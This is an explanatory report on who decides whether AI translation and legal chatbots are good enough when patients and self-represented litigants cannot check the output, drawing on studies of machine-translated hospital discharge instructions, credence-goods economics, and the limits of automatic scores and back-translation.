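# Who decides an AI system is good enough when its users cannot check the output

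## Why some users cannot check what a system gives them

Hospitals, courts, charities and public agencies increasingly use AI to produce text that people have to act on, such as translated medical instructions, answers to legal questions and help with benefit applications. Those people often cannot tell whether the text is right, so someone else must decide whether the system is good enough, and someone must answer for its errors. The deploying organisation is the one that puts the system into use, such as a hospital or court. The affected person is the patient, litigant or claimant who must act on the output or live with its result.

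Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner goes home from an emergency department with instructions that her doctor wrote in English and a program translated into Vietnamese. The English version warns her not to take ibuprofen with the blood thinner, but the translation omits the "not". The sentence is still fluent Vietnamese, so she has no reason to suspect an error.

The doctor, as sender, can read only the source text, and the patient, as recipient, can read only the output. It would take a bilingual reviewer to compare the two and find the missing word. Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025), in *Translation in the Hands of Many*, point out that lay users of translation software often do not know one or both of the languages, which makes them more vulnerable to its errors. Even a bilingual reviewer may need help, because it can take expert knowledge to tell whether an error of meaning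 poses a clinical risk (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025, *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*).

Users may also be unable to check an answer written in their own language. A tenant who asks a chatbot how many days she has to answer an eviction notice can read "ten days", but she does not know the statute or local court rule behind the answer, or which of them governs her case. The same is true of someone who learns from an online assistant that she earns too much for food assistance and has never seen the income rules. In one respect they are worse off than the patient, who can show her page to a bilingual neighbour. The tenant would need a lawyer to check her answer, and she probably asked the chatbot because she did not have one.

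About three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to Lou and Shin (2026) in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. They argue that these litigants tend to bury or omit the facts that matter, so their questions are the most likely to draw a wrong answer from a model, and that they are also the least equipped to notice one. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) adds that litigants without lawyers have no access to the commercial databases in which a lawyer would look up a case, and often do not know that AI can invent one.

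It is less clear whether people check anyway. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) collected 153 Reddit accounts by people who had used AI for a real legal problem. A minority described some check, such as putting the question to a second model. The rest mentioned none, which is only weak evidence that they didn't check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing.

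### How the text comes about, and why it reads so well

Machine translation is the translation of text or speech by software. Current systems learn from very large collections of text, much of it paired across languages. They write a translation one word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing one that is probable given the original sentence and the translation so far. A chatbot built on a large language model works in much the same way, except that it continues a conversation. Further training pushes models towards accurate answers, and they have improved a great deal. But they produce false sentences by the same process as true ones, and the two look alike. When a model presents as fact something that is false or absent from its sources, people usually call it a hallucination.

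Many organisations try to limit hallucination with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a chosen set of documents, such as a court's own help pages, for passages that resemble the user's question. It then gives those passages and the question to the model, which writes an answer from them, often with citations. The search can still fetch the wrong passage, or the model can misstate the right one. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained of legal research tools that cite real cases for principles that the defender, on reading the cases, found they did not contain.

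Citations can mislead experts as well. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them a retrieval system's answer with its sources and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the system was wrong, physicians who saw no support in the cited sources kept their own answer 23 times out of 25, while those who thought a source backed the system kept it only 8 times out of 23. These counts are small, and the questions with plausible-looking sources may have been harder. Still, the physicians had their own answers to fall back on, which the tenant and the patient do not have.

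Readers use fluency as a clue to accuracy. Carpuat and colleagues report from earlier studies that awkward or ungrammatical output lowers readers' trust in a translation more than errors of meaning do. Yet errors of meaning can do more damage when someone acts on the text. So if a system gets better at grammar faster than at meaning, its errors may become harder to notice.

### Credence goods

Economists call a product or service a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. A shopper can inspect a coat before buying it and can judge a wine by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a category for services such as repairs, where neither method works. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses the example of a car that runs again after a visit to the garage. The owner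 can tell that the fault has gone, but not whether the expensive new part was necessary or whether the mechanic fitted it. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) restates the 1973 argument that sellers tend persistently to prescribe more than the job requires, even under competition, because customers lack the expertise to assess what they need and it is cheaper to have the same firm diagnose and fix the fault.

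A translated leaflet is much like a car repair, but there are two differences. The car owner knows whether the car starts, whereas the patient may never learn whether her page was right. The mechanic also knows what he did, whereas a hospital that buys translation software may be as unable to check the output as its patients are. The vendor has not read that particular page either, so a bad leaflet can go out without anyone cheating.

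The warning about ordinary market signals also applies here, especially to complaints. Suppose a hospital hands out 1,000 machine-translated leaflets, and 30 of them (3%) contain a serious error. Some patients follow the wrong instruction and come to no harm, while others get worse and blame the illness. If someone traces only one error in thirty back to the leaflet, the hospital receives a single complaint. A manager who treats complaints as the error rate will then put it at 0.1%, a thirtieth of the true figure. Complaints may also fail to show that the system has become worse. If the number of bad leaflets doubled to 60, and each error had an independent one-in-thirty chance of being traced, the hospital would still receive one complaint or none about 40% of the time.

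Real reporting systems also miss a lot of harm. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that hospitals' own systems missed half of the harm that inspectors had identified among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) gives the figure as 49% of 266 events. Harm from a leaflet happens at home, without the staff who were nearby when these events happened on the ward.

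Patients who do suspect a mistake seldom complain in writing. *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events*, a study from Tromsø in Norway, covers 1,116 people who believed that something had gone wrong in their care. About 41% had considered complaining, and 11% had complained in writing. Some groups complain less than others. *Learning from complaints in healthcare*, a review, found that ethnic minorities and lower-income groups were underrepresented among complainants in several countries. *If They Help Us, We Can Help Them*, a study of a hospital in northern Australia, cites an official finding that Indigenous people are "grossly underrepresented in complaints figures". The study's remedies include letting patients complain in their first language. Patients who need a translated leaflet are therefore among those least likely to complain.

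Ratings have a different weakness because people can give them without knowing whether the answer was right. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants gave similar ratings to doctors' answers and to AI answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' replies to patients' questions. The physicians rated the chatbots differently, while the laypeople rated them all about equally. This second study is very small, but its result is consistent with a legal experiment, *Objection Overruled!* (2024), in which laypeople who did not know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's.

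Using a system repeatedly does not necessarily reveal its errors either. A tenant who loses a case because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline may never connect the loss with the chatbot. The survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that regular use was the strongest predictor of trust in what the models produce. Good experiences may build trust, or people who already trust the models may use them more, but the survey cannot show that the trust is deserved.

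In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested possible remedies in a trading game with 936 participants, in which sellers knew what buyers needed and buyers did not. Letting sellers build a reputation, by allowing buyers to recognise them from earlier rounds, made little difference to how well the market worked. Competition lowered prices but did not improve efficiency as long as sellers could still supply too little. Liability made a big difference, but the experimenters imposed it by removing the seller's option to supply inadequate quality. Outside the laboratory, an injured person has to discover the error before a liability rule can help her.

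### Who could judge instead

If the affected person cannot judge the output, the task falls to someone with other information and other interests.

| Possible judge | What they can see | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Test scores, the design, sometimes usage logs; rarely what became of the person | Sales and reputation |
| Deploying organisation | Its own trials, logs and complaints, and the money saved | Budget, public trust, lawsuits |
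| Front-line worker | The person's reactions; often only one side of a translation | Time; their job, if they take the blame |
| Professional body | What competent work looks like, and how members behave | The profession's standing and its members' income |
| Regulator | What organisations must report and what its staff can inspect | Political support, whether it allows harm or blocks something useful |
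| Court | One dispute in great detail, long after the event | Little directly, beyond reversal on appeal |
| Affected person | The output, and sometimes its consequences | Health, home, income |

In practice, the person who decides that a system is good enough may be any worker with a phone. Carpuat and colleagues cite a survey of 2,520 British public service professionals, 33% of whom had used machine translation at work. Formal training was uncommon, and many relied on their own devices and free public tools. In such cases a nurse or police officer has in effect approved the system, perhaps without a manager knowing.

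Vendors have the most test data, but it may describe the wrong users. Lou and Shin object that every legal benchmark (a standard set of test questions) they know of uses questions that experts have already tidied up by putting the facts in order and removing irrelevant ones. A high score is therefore much better evidence of how the model would serve a lawyer than of how it would serve a frightened tenant typing on a phone.

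Professional bodies traditionally judge advisers in advance so that clients do not have to judge the advice. American states reserve legal advice to licensed attorneys for this reason. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) explains that an unlicensed person may give general legal information but may not apply the law to someone's particular situation. Chatbots hold no licence, yet users regularly ask them about particular situations. A lawyer who gives bad advice may owe damages. When chatbots have invented cases, however, judges have sanctioned the self-represented litigants who cited them, although those litigants were the least able to spot the error.

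### Good enough for what, and compared with what

A system is fit for purpose if it is good enough for a stated use, group of people and level of risk. Carpuat and colleagues explain that translation scholars have long preferred this standard to a single quality score. The same software may be fit for translating a clinic's opening hours but not a dose. Savoldi and colleagues suggest looking for usability thresholds, levels of quality below which a translation no longer benefits its user.

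Any such threshold depends on the baseline, which is what one compares the system with. The baseline can be perfection, a qualified professional, or what the person would otherwise get. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital's software makes a serious error in 3% of leaflets. A professional translator would do so in 0.5%, but on a Friday night she cannot deliver before Monday. Without the software, a relative would read the English page aloud, with serious errors 10% of the time. The software fails against perfection and against the translator, but it beats the relative. On Monday morning, when the translator is available, her work is what the patient would otherwise get, so the software fails that comparison too.

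Some evidence supports the assumption about relatives. *Complications of exercise and pharmacologic stress echocardiography*, a review of heart stress testing, notes that untrained stand-in interpreters make significantly more errors with potential consequences than professionals do.

The case for comparing legal AI tools with realistic alternatives rests on how little legal help there is. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans get no help or not enough for 92% of their civil legal problems, a figure that Owens and colleagues cite. In *Scaling Justice*, Markovich (2026) argues that evaluators should make this comparison, "especially when the alternative is no help at all". She directs the Justice Technology Association, so she has an interest in the answer, but her point is fair because lawyers make mistakes and printed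 guides go out of date. She also quotes a university instructor who likens withholding these tools to withholding life-saving medicine because of possible side effects. That comparison also supports testing the tools first, since new medicines normally have to pass trials.

Comparing a system with what its users would get without it has two problems. Wrong help can be worse than no help, because a confident wrong answer can stop a tenant who would otherwise have kept looking. The organisation that deploys the system also partly controls the alternative, so a hospital that dismisses its translators makes its software look better without improving it.

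Averages cause a separate problem, whichever baseline one picks. Carpuat and colleagues warn that general benchmarks can hide rare but extreme errors, and they can also hide high error rates for whole groups of people. Suppose 900 of the hospital's 1,000 leaflets are in Spanish and 100 are in Khmer, and the 30 bad ones include 10 in Spanish and 20 in Khmer. The overall error rate is still 3%, well below the relative's 10%. But the rate is about 1% for Spanish readers and 20% for Khmer readers, who would get half as many errors if a relative read the page aloud. If only one error in thirty is traced, the hospital should expect less than one complaint from Khmer readers.

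## Machine-translated discharge instructions in American hospitals

Discharge instructions are the pages a patient takes home from a hospital or emergency department. They give the diagnosis, the medicines to take, the next appointment and the symptoms that require an immediate return, which clinicians call return precautions. Part of the text usually comes from templates, and a clinician types the rest for that patient.

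Patients who read little English often get their discharge instructions in English. According to *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021), most American hospitals can provide an interpreter by phone but have a gap in written translation. The electronic record may hold ready-made sheets in several languages for common diagnoses, but it has no translations of instructions written for one patient, such as "come to the eye clinic at 8 on Thursday and bring your records". A professional translator can provide these, but it usually takes days. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) puts the turnaround at 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases, and by then many emergency patients have left.

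*Unveiling the gaps*, a 2025 study of emergency department discharges, found that 55% of patients who preferred another language got instructions in that language, while 99% of English speakers did. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites another study that put the figure for non-English speakers at only 8%. Translation also cannot restore warnings that the clinician never wrote. In the 2025 study, return precautions appeared in 91% of the English speakers' instructions and 61% of the other patients'.

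Machine translation often enters a hospital informally, when a clinician pastes discharge instructions into Google Translate. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hospital has generally not approved this use and cannot audit it afterwards. Some hospitals instead run a model they choose on a cloud service that meets patient privacy rules. Others can buy a finished product. MultiLingual's *Commence™ and The Language Group Launch Fetch*, a vendor's announcement, advertises AI translation with human review inside Epic, a widely used record system, with delivery "in minutes".

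### The first tests

In 2019 and early 2020, Taira and colleagues ran 20 common emergency department instructions through Google Translate in seven languages. They asked 20 bilingual volunteers from outside health care to explain what each translation meant. The translations kept the original meaning in 82.5% of cases overall, with 94% for Spanish and 55% for Armenian. In one Armenian translation, an instruction to take ibuprofen as needed for pain became an instruction to take an anti-tank missile. The first Farsi worksheet was illegible because the text ran from left to right, and a doctor who does not read Farsi would probably have given it to a patient.

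The accuracy of machine translation still varies by language, even with large language models. Healio's *AI comparable to professional translation for patient discharges in some languages* (2024) reports a test of ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on 20 standard paediatric instructions. In Spanish and Portuguese, both tools made about as few clinically significant errors as professional translators. In Haitian Creole, the rate of potentially significant errors was 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for professionals. One of the researchers, Priscilla Gonzalez, saw a use for the tools in small clinics without interpreters, while another, Ryan Brewster, thought it too early to endorse them for clinical care.

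### Post-editing in six languages

Brewster then led a larger test with Tse and colleagues, published as *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025. They used 20 real texts that doctors at a children's hospital had written for families. The texts averaged 75 words and needed the reading skills of a 15- to 18-year-old. The researchers obtained three versions of each text in Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, simplified Chinese, Somali and Spanish. GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) wrote one from a short prompt, a professional linguist wrote another from scratch, and a different linguist produced the third by correcting GPT-4o's draft, which is called post-editing.

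Forty-two people (12 linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers) rated the translations, with six to eight raters for each language. They saw the English next to each translation but did not know who or what had produced it. They used a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the best, which most studies in this field share in some form. Raters scored meaning (whether the translation preserved the intent), severity (the risk of clinical harm, where 5 means none) and overall quality. The linguists also scored adequacy (how much of the information the translation preserved) and fluency.

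GPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali. Its overall quality in Armenian averaged 2.4, against 3.6 for the professional translation and 3.9 for the post-edited one. Its Arabic and Chinese were also generally below professional level, but by less. Its Spanish was comparable to the professional translation, and so was its Bengali, at 3.6 against 3.5. The Bengali result surprised the researchers because Bengali, like Armenian and Somali, usually counts as a language with little digital text for a model to learn from. A hospital therefore has to test a model's quality in a language, because it can't infer it from how much of that language is online.

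Post-editing brought overall quality level with professional work in Arabic, Chinese and Somali and above it in Armenian, Bengali and Spanish. When raters picked a favourite, they chose the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%. Unedited GPT-4o was the least popular choice everywhere except in Spanish, and in Armenian it got 5% of the votes. Post-editing was also quicker:

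| Language | Minutes to post-edit | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| All six | 7.1 | 16.8 |

The Somali results deserve some suspicion. GPT-4o's Somali drafts were among its worst, yet the editor spent under four minutes on each, and the linguists rated the edited versions below the professional ones for adequacy and fluency. The Armenian editor also started from poor drafts, but spent almost as long as a translator would and produced a better version than the professional one. Perhaps the Somali editor let errors through because the draft was already there. The study can't show whether this happened, since different people did the editing and the translating, but over-reliance on the draft is a known risk of editing machine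 translations. Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, suggest that the software should occasionally ask translators to justify leaving a sentence unchanged.

How much work post-editing saves also depends on how much the editor changes. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Implementation Impacts in Social and Health Care*, a 2025 case study in a Finnish public health service, found that translators accepted only 11% of the Swedish segments and 16% of the English ones without edits. Many of those edits may have been matters of taste, but they still took work.

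The times in the table exclude time spent in queues and on administration. If a page takes 17 minutes of work but arrives days later, most of the delay is waiting. Saving ten minutes a page lets the same translators handle more pages, which may shorten the queue, but the study did not measure whether any family would have received the translation before going home.

The raters agreed only moderately. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if all the variation in scores came from real differences between translations, was between 0.50 and 0.61 for five of the languages and 0.77 for Armenian. Roughly half of the variation in the Arabic scores came from something else, such as differences in the raters' strictness or dialect. A hospital that asks one bilingual doctor to look over a few samples is relying on a noisy measure. All 42 raters could also read the English, unlike a patient who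 has only the translation.

### Seattle Children's Hospital

Martos and colleagues describe how Seattle Children's chose a translation tool and how it performed. The hospital compared two Microsoft products, a translation system (Azure AI Translator) and a large language model. The language services team tried both on two sets of discharge instructions per language and preferred the translation system. The informatics leaders, who would have to run the tool, also strongly preferred it because they feared that the language model would hallucinate. Neither group had much evidence at that stage.

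The hospital then tried to improve the system by feeding it 1,917 Spanish, 433 Vietnamese and 216 Chinese documents that hospital translators had already approved. Bilingual staff found that only the Vietnamese output got better. The vendor had not enabled this option for Somali, where the translations turned out to need the most improvement.

For the main test, the researchers split 34 sets of instructions that the hospital had issued into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words, and had each section translated by the software and by professionals. Professional translators then scored every section without knowing whether the software or a professional had translated it. A score of 1 meant that an error harms the patient, as when a translation omitted an instruction to take rescue medication or turned a feeding tube into a "test tube". A 2 meant that it impairs care, as when a warning to expect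 "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". A 3 meant that it delays care, as with an unintelligible word in a list of reasons to call the cardiologist. The researchers counted any section scored 1 to 3 as containing a clinically impactful error.

| Language | Sections with such an error: software | Sections: professional | Whole instructions: software | Whole instructions: professional |
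|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Patients receive whole instructions, so the right-hand columns are closer to what they experience. Longer documents have more chances to contain an error, and a document is counted even if the error's only effect would be a delayed phone call. Even so, the raters, who were professionals themselves, thought that more than half of the professional Chinese versions contained an error that could affect care. The raters may also have recognised the software's style and marked it down, though this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the Somali one.

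The software looks safe only in Spanish, and the evidence for that is weaker than the section scores suggest. Eight of the 34 Spanish software translations contained a clinically impactful error, compared with four of the professional ones. With so few documents, chance could easily produce that difference. But the researchers chose their sample size to detect differences in average section scores, so the test could have missed a real doubling in the number of translations with such errors.

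### How an automatic score can miss a dangerous error

Human rating is slow, and hospitals struggle to find any raters for some languages. Developers therefore often use automatic scores, which a computer calculates in seconds. The best known, BLEU, compares the software's translation with a professional's translation of the same text. It calculates the share of the software's words that also appear in the professional version, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the software's version is too short. Scores range from 0 to 100.

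As an example in English, suppose the professional version is "do not take ibuprofen with this medicine" and the software produces "do take ibuprofen with this medicine". All 6 of its words match, as do 4 of its 5 pairs, 3 of its 4 triples and 2 of its 3 runs of four. After the deduction for length, it scores 67. If the software instead produced "never take ibuprofen with this drug", which is safe, only 4 of the 6 words, 3 of the 5 pairs, 2 of the 4 triples and 1 of the 3 runs of four would match. It would score 43, which is 24 points lower than the dangerous sentence. Losing a word lowers the score less in a longer text. If a 75-word page otherwise matches the professional version exactly, dropping one "not" still leaves a score of about 97.

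Newer scores are meant to compare meaning. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is 1 when they point the same way. But texts about the same subject tend to score high even when they contradict each other.

A team at the University of Colorado tested both kinds of score on Spanish emergency department instructions that language models had translated. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) reports that the scores often suggested high quality where clinicians disagreed. They often failed to detect wrong medication instructions, missing return precautions and mistakes of negation or urgency. Yanjun Gao, one of the researchers, gave the example of "take with food" becoming "do not take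 with food". She and her colleagues also noted that scores based on meaning may fail to distinguish "daily" from "twice daily". Lammert does not name the models or give error counts, so the article is evidence that these failures happen, but it does not show how often.

The Colorado team also used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which human reviewers mark and classify each error and grade it as minor, major or critical. According to William Mundo, who led the study, MQM scores were also often high where clinicians found problems with accuracy and fluency. The team now advises hospitals to use automatic scores only to choose between models, MQM for a closer assessment, and human oversight for passages where a mistake could hurt someone.

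The most recent of the translation studies, *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 vaccine and cancer leaflets in eight languages, using only automatic scores. In the main test, each model translated a leaflet and then translated the result back into English for comparison with the original. On a meaning-based score from 0 to 1, the models averaged between 0.92 and 0.99. Haitian Creole scored as well as Spanish (0.955 and 0.954).

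If human raters confirmed this result, it would be a big change from the Haitian Creole results of 2024, but there are reasons to wait for their ratings. Professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94 on the same test, below Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Those two models may translate better than professionals, but a literal translation may also end up closer to the original wording than a natural one when it is translated back. In direct comparisons with professional translations, the models did score lower in languages with little online text than in widely used ones. The leaflets are also tidier than what a doctor types at the end of a shift, and they are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that their scores may miss invented doses and reversed instructions, and that their data cannot justify relaxing human review.

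### Human ratings of large language models

The evidence from human raters is strongest for Spanish. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish* (Ray, Kats and colleagues, 2025), three professional medical translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) to score translations of 20 real paediatric texts. GPT-4o and human translators scored 1.6 points apart on a 100-point scale, and the raters preferred GPT-4o's version 52% of the time. Carreras Tartak and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 100 real emergency department texts at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Physicians and certified interpreters gave its translations average scores of 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5.

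A pilot presented in May 2026, *Evaluating the Safety and Impact of Large Language Model Spanish Translations*, went further and gave the translations to patients. Forty-three Spanish speakers received the usual instructions and a translation by Claude Sonnet 3.5. A Spanish-speaking physician reviewed every translation within 24 hours, which for many patients would have been after they got home. The physician found one clinically significant error, an ambiguous word for "driving". That is a rate of 2.3%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as 12%. In later interviews, these patients understood the return precautions better than an earlier group without translations, with a median score of 2 out of 4 compared with 1. The groups did about the same on most other topics, such as the diagnosis and prescriptions.

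Results for other languages are weaker. Wu and colleagues had professional translators rate machine translations of four emergency texts into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, produced with the public versions of three tools from September 2024. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79 out of 5, Microsoft Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The translators found potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google Translate and none from ChatGPT-4, but four texts provide only weak evidence of safety. At Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, Jue (2026) asked the hospital's translators to work out what phrases translated by ChatGPT and Google Translate meant without seeing the English. They found nonsense and invented words in the Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali translations.

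Where these studies give the version of the language model that people rated, it was available by the end of 2024. Newer models may well be much better at Somali or Armenian. The automatic scores are slight evidence of this, but they are poor at detecting the errors that matter most here.

### From a score to a decision

Each health system writes its own policy on whether numbers like these are good enough to use a translation system. Federal rules require a qualified human translator to check machine translations of critical texts, but Lopez and colleagues found no detailed guidance from government or professional bodies on how to evaluate such a system, and no standard for an acceptable error rate. In a survey that Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite, 57% of American physicians either used AI translation or planned to within a year.

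Researchers set the cut-offs in the published tests, sometimes with help. Ray and colleagues decided in advance to count a gap of up to 5 MQM points as equivalent. In Seattle, the researchers and the language services staff agreed that the software could score up to 0.2 points below the professionals on the five-point scale. To pass, the whole margin of error around the measured gap had to be under 0.2. In Spanish, the software passed on adequacy, where the gap could have been as large as 0.19, but failed on meaning, where it could have been as large as 0.20, so a slightly different cut-off would have changed one of these results.

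A limit on average scores also doesn't determine how many dangerous errors are tolerable. If the software matched the professionals on nineteen sections out of twenty but scored 1 instead of 5 on the twentieth, the average would fall by 0.2. Slightly clumsy wording throughout could lower it by the same amount. Martos and colleagues dealt with this by counting clinically impactful errors separately.

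Beth Israel's researchers set a rule that a translation would get further review if any reviewer scored it 3 or lower on any measure. This happened once in 100 texts, when a reviewer objected to *conmoción cerebral* as the Spanish for "concussion". The score only triggered the review, and people then decided to keep the translation because the term was one of several accepted ones.

The differences between languages make a single approval for "translation" hard to defend. Lopez and colleagues recommend approving particular combinations of language and document. A hospital might start with routine discharge summaries in Spanish and leave Korean consent forms for surgery to human translators until the model has performed well on them. They recommend testing first on old records, where an error cannot hurt anyone, then in a small pilot, and again whenever the model changes. Retesting is easy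 to neglect, but the Seattle experience with extra documents shows that a change meant as an improvement may not be one.

It is less clear who gives final approval. In Seattle, the language services team and the informatics leaders both influenced the choice of tool. Lopez and colleagues propose that the translation team do the regular manual checks and keep final responsibility for each page. They would like the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, to examine machine translation when it inspects language services. They also propose telling patients, in consent forms or in the discharge packet, that software produced the first draft and a person checked it. Patients could help test the translations by reading a translated page and answering questions about its five most important points.

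### Is a flawed translation better than none?

The argument for using the software before it is perfect starts with the patients who now go home with instructions in English and may try to get them translated on their own. *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*, a 2026 study of 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers, found that they ran untranslated medical text through translation software themselves or asked relatives, including their children, for help. All 20 wanted the hospital to provide translation. If the family is going to use a machine anyway, the hospital can at least choose a better one and keep a record of what it produced. Anyaegbuna and colleagues add that requiring human review may leave speakers of less common languages with no translation, because qualified translators are hardest to find for those languages.

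Vendors also make a financial case for translation. MultiLingual's announcement cites one large health system's estimate that 14% of patients discharged without translated instructions were readmitted, at an average cost of $15,200 each. Showing that translation would prevent these readmissions would require the rate among similar patients who did receive translated instructions.

Taira and colleagues dispute the choice of baseline. They would give the patient the English page, have a qualified interpreter read it to her over the phone, and then ask her to explain it back in her own words. Jue recommends something similar. Since most hospitals already have phone interpreters, this conversation is often the realistic alternative to a machine translation. But it leaves the patient with no instructions she can read at home, and a busy clinician may skip it.

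Another objection is that the software is worst where the need is greatest. Spanish speakers already have the most translated material and the most interpreters. Somali families have far fewer alternatives, but the Seattle software would not have given them a usable one, because 92% of sections contained a clinically impactful error. A family given a page in English at least knows that they need help, but a fluent translation with the wrong dose gives them no such warning. Keeping the English alongside the translation, as the Spanish pilot apparently did, lets a bilingual relative or the next doctor catch a mistake.

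It is also uncertain how much even an accurate translation helps patients understand. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, a randomised study in London, gave healthy Bengali- and Sylheti-speaking adults either a machine or a professional translation of a booklet about cancer drugs. The machine translation had 11 errors that changed the meaning, compared with 1 in the professional translation. Of the 121 readers, 15.7% understood what the treatment was meant to achieve, with no difference between the two groups. The errors may still have mattered, because the study's main question covered only one point and few readers in either group answered it correctly. But a hospital that pays for better translation and not for plainer English or follow-up calls may find that patients understand little more than before.

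## Experiments that help people judge a translation they cannot read

Researchers have tried to help people who can read either the original or the translation, but not both, by giving them extra information about the translation. In most of these experiments, the sender, who can read the original, must decide whether to pass the translation on or ask a bilingual person to check it first.

### What people do without help

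In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied people who receive translations. They asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Each visitor read four of her messages in Spanish, with English translations, and chose which of two pictures showed the place she described. The second and third translations contained errors. One rendered *Vi una historia cobrar vida* ("I saw a story come to life") as "I saw history come to life", and the wrong picture showed a historical speech on a screen.

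Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed the errors and still chose correctly. Those with some Spanish or none chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, but they were about as confident as they were with correct translations. Visitors with no Spanish did not give reliably lower ratings even to broken English, such as "the white speakers hanging from the aol". Only 63 visitors had no Spanish, so about 20 saw each kind of error, and the study could have missed a modest difference.

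Researchers call it over-reliance when people act on output they should have rejected. Xiao and colleagues think these visitors over-relied on the translation because they had no way to assess it, not because they were sure it was right. Visitors who lost points through a misleading translation were more likely to try comparing the Spanish with the English, but this did not help those who knew little Spanish. The visitors also learned after each choice whether they had been right, which patients seldom do.

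People may still judge a translation poorly when they can see the original. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 306 people rated translations shown next to their source. They gave higher ratings to versions that kept more of the content when the text was a simple story, but showed no reliable preference when it was difficult literary or philosophical prose.

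### Back-translation

The most familiar aid is back-translation, in which software translates the output back into the source language so that the sender can compare two texts she can read. If the Vietnamese translation of a leaflet omits the "not" in "do not take ibuprofen", the English back-translation should omit it too.

But the software can also make mistakes when it translates the leaflet back. It may introduce an error that makes a correct leaflet look wrong, or repair an error and make a wrong leaflet look right. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) cites an old example in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back as perfect English. A literal translation of an idiom can be nonsense to a foreign reader and still translate back into the original words.

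Oksanen measured how often this happens in manuals for farm machinery. He planted errors in translations into 24 languages, for example by weakening "must" to "should", and had a small language model translate them back into English. Excluding errors that removed a condition, 87% of the planted errors were visible in the back-translations. He then trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer. Its scores on standard measures of translation quality rose, but the share of visible errors fell to 67%. For weakened obligations, it fell from 94% to 30%. The model had apparently learned the manufacturer's usual sentences so well that it wrote "must" even where the translation had "should".

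A larger model might do this less, but a hospital could have the same problem if it checked its leaflets with back-translation software that it had trained on its own approved leaflets. Ordinary quality scores would not reveal the problem, since they improved in Oksanen's test.

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) found in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* that back-translation made people more confident in translations they had produced with software, although the translations were no better.

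### Quality estimation

Quality estimation software scores a translation without a correct version to compare it with. Developers collect many texts, their translations, and people's ratings of those translations, then train a model to predict the ratings. The model can then read a new text and its translation and estimate how people would rate the translation. Someone still has to decide which scores are good enough.

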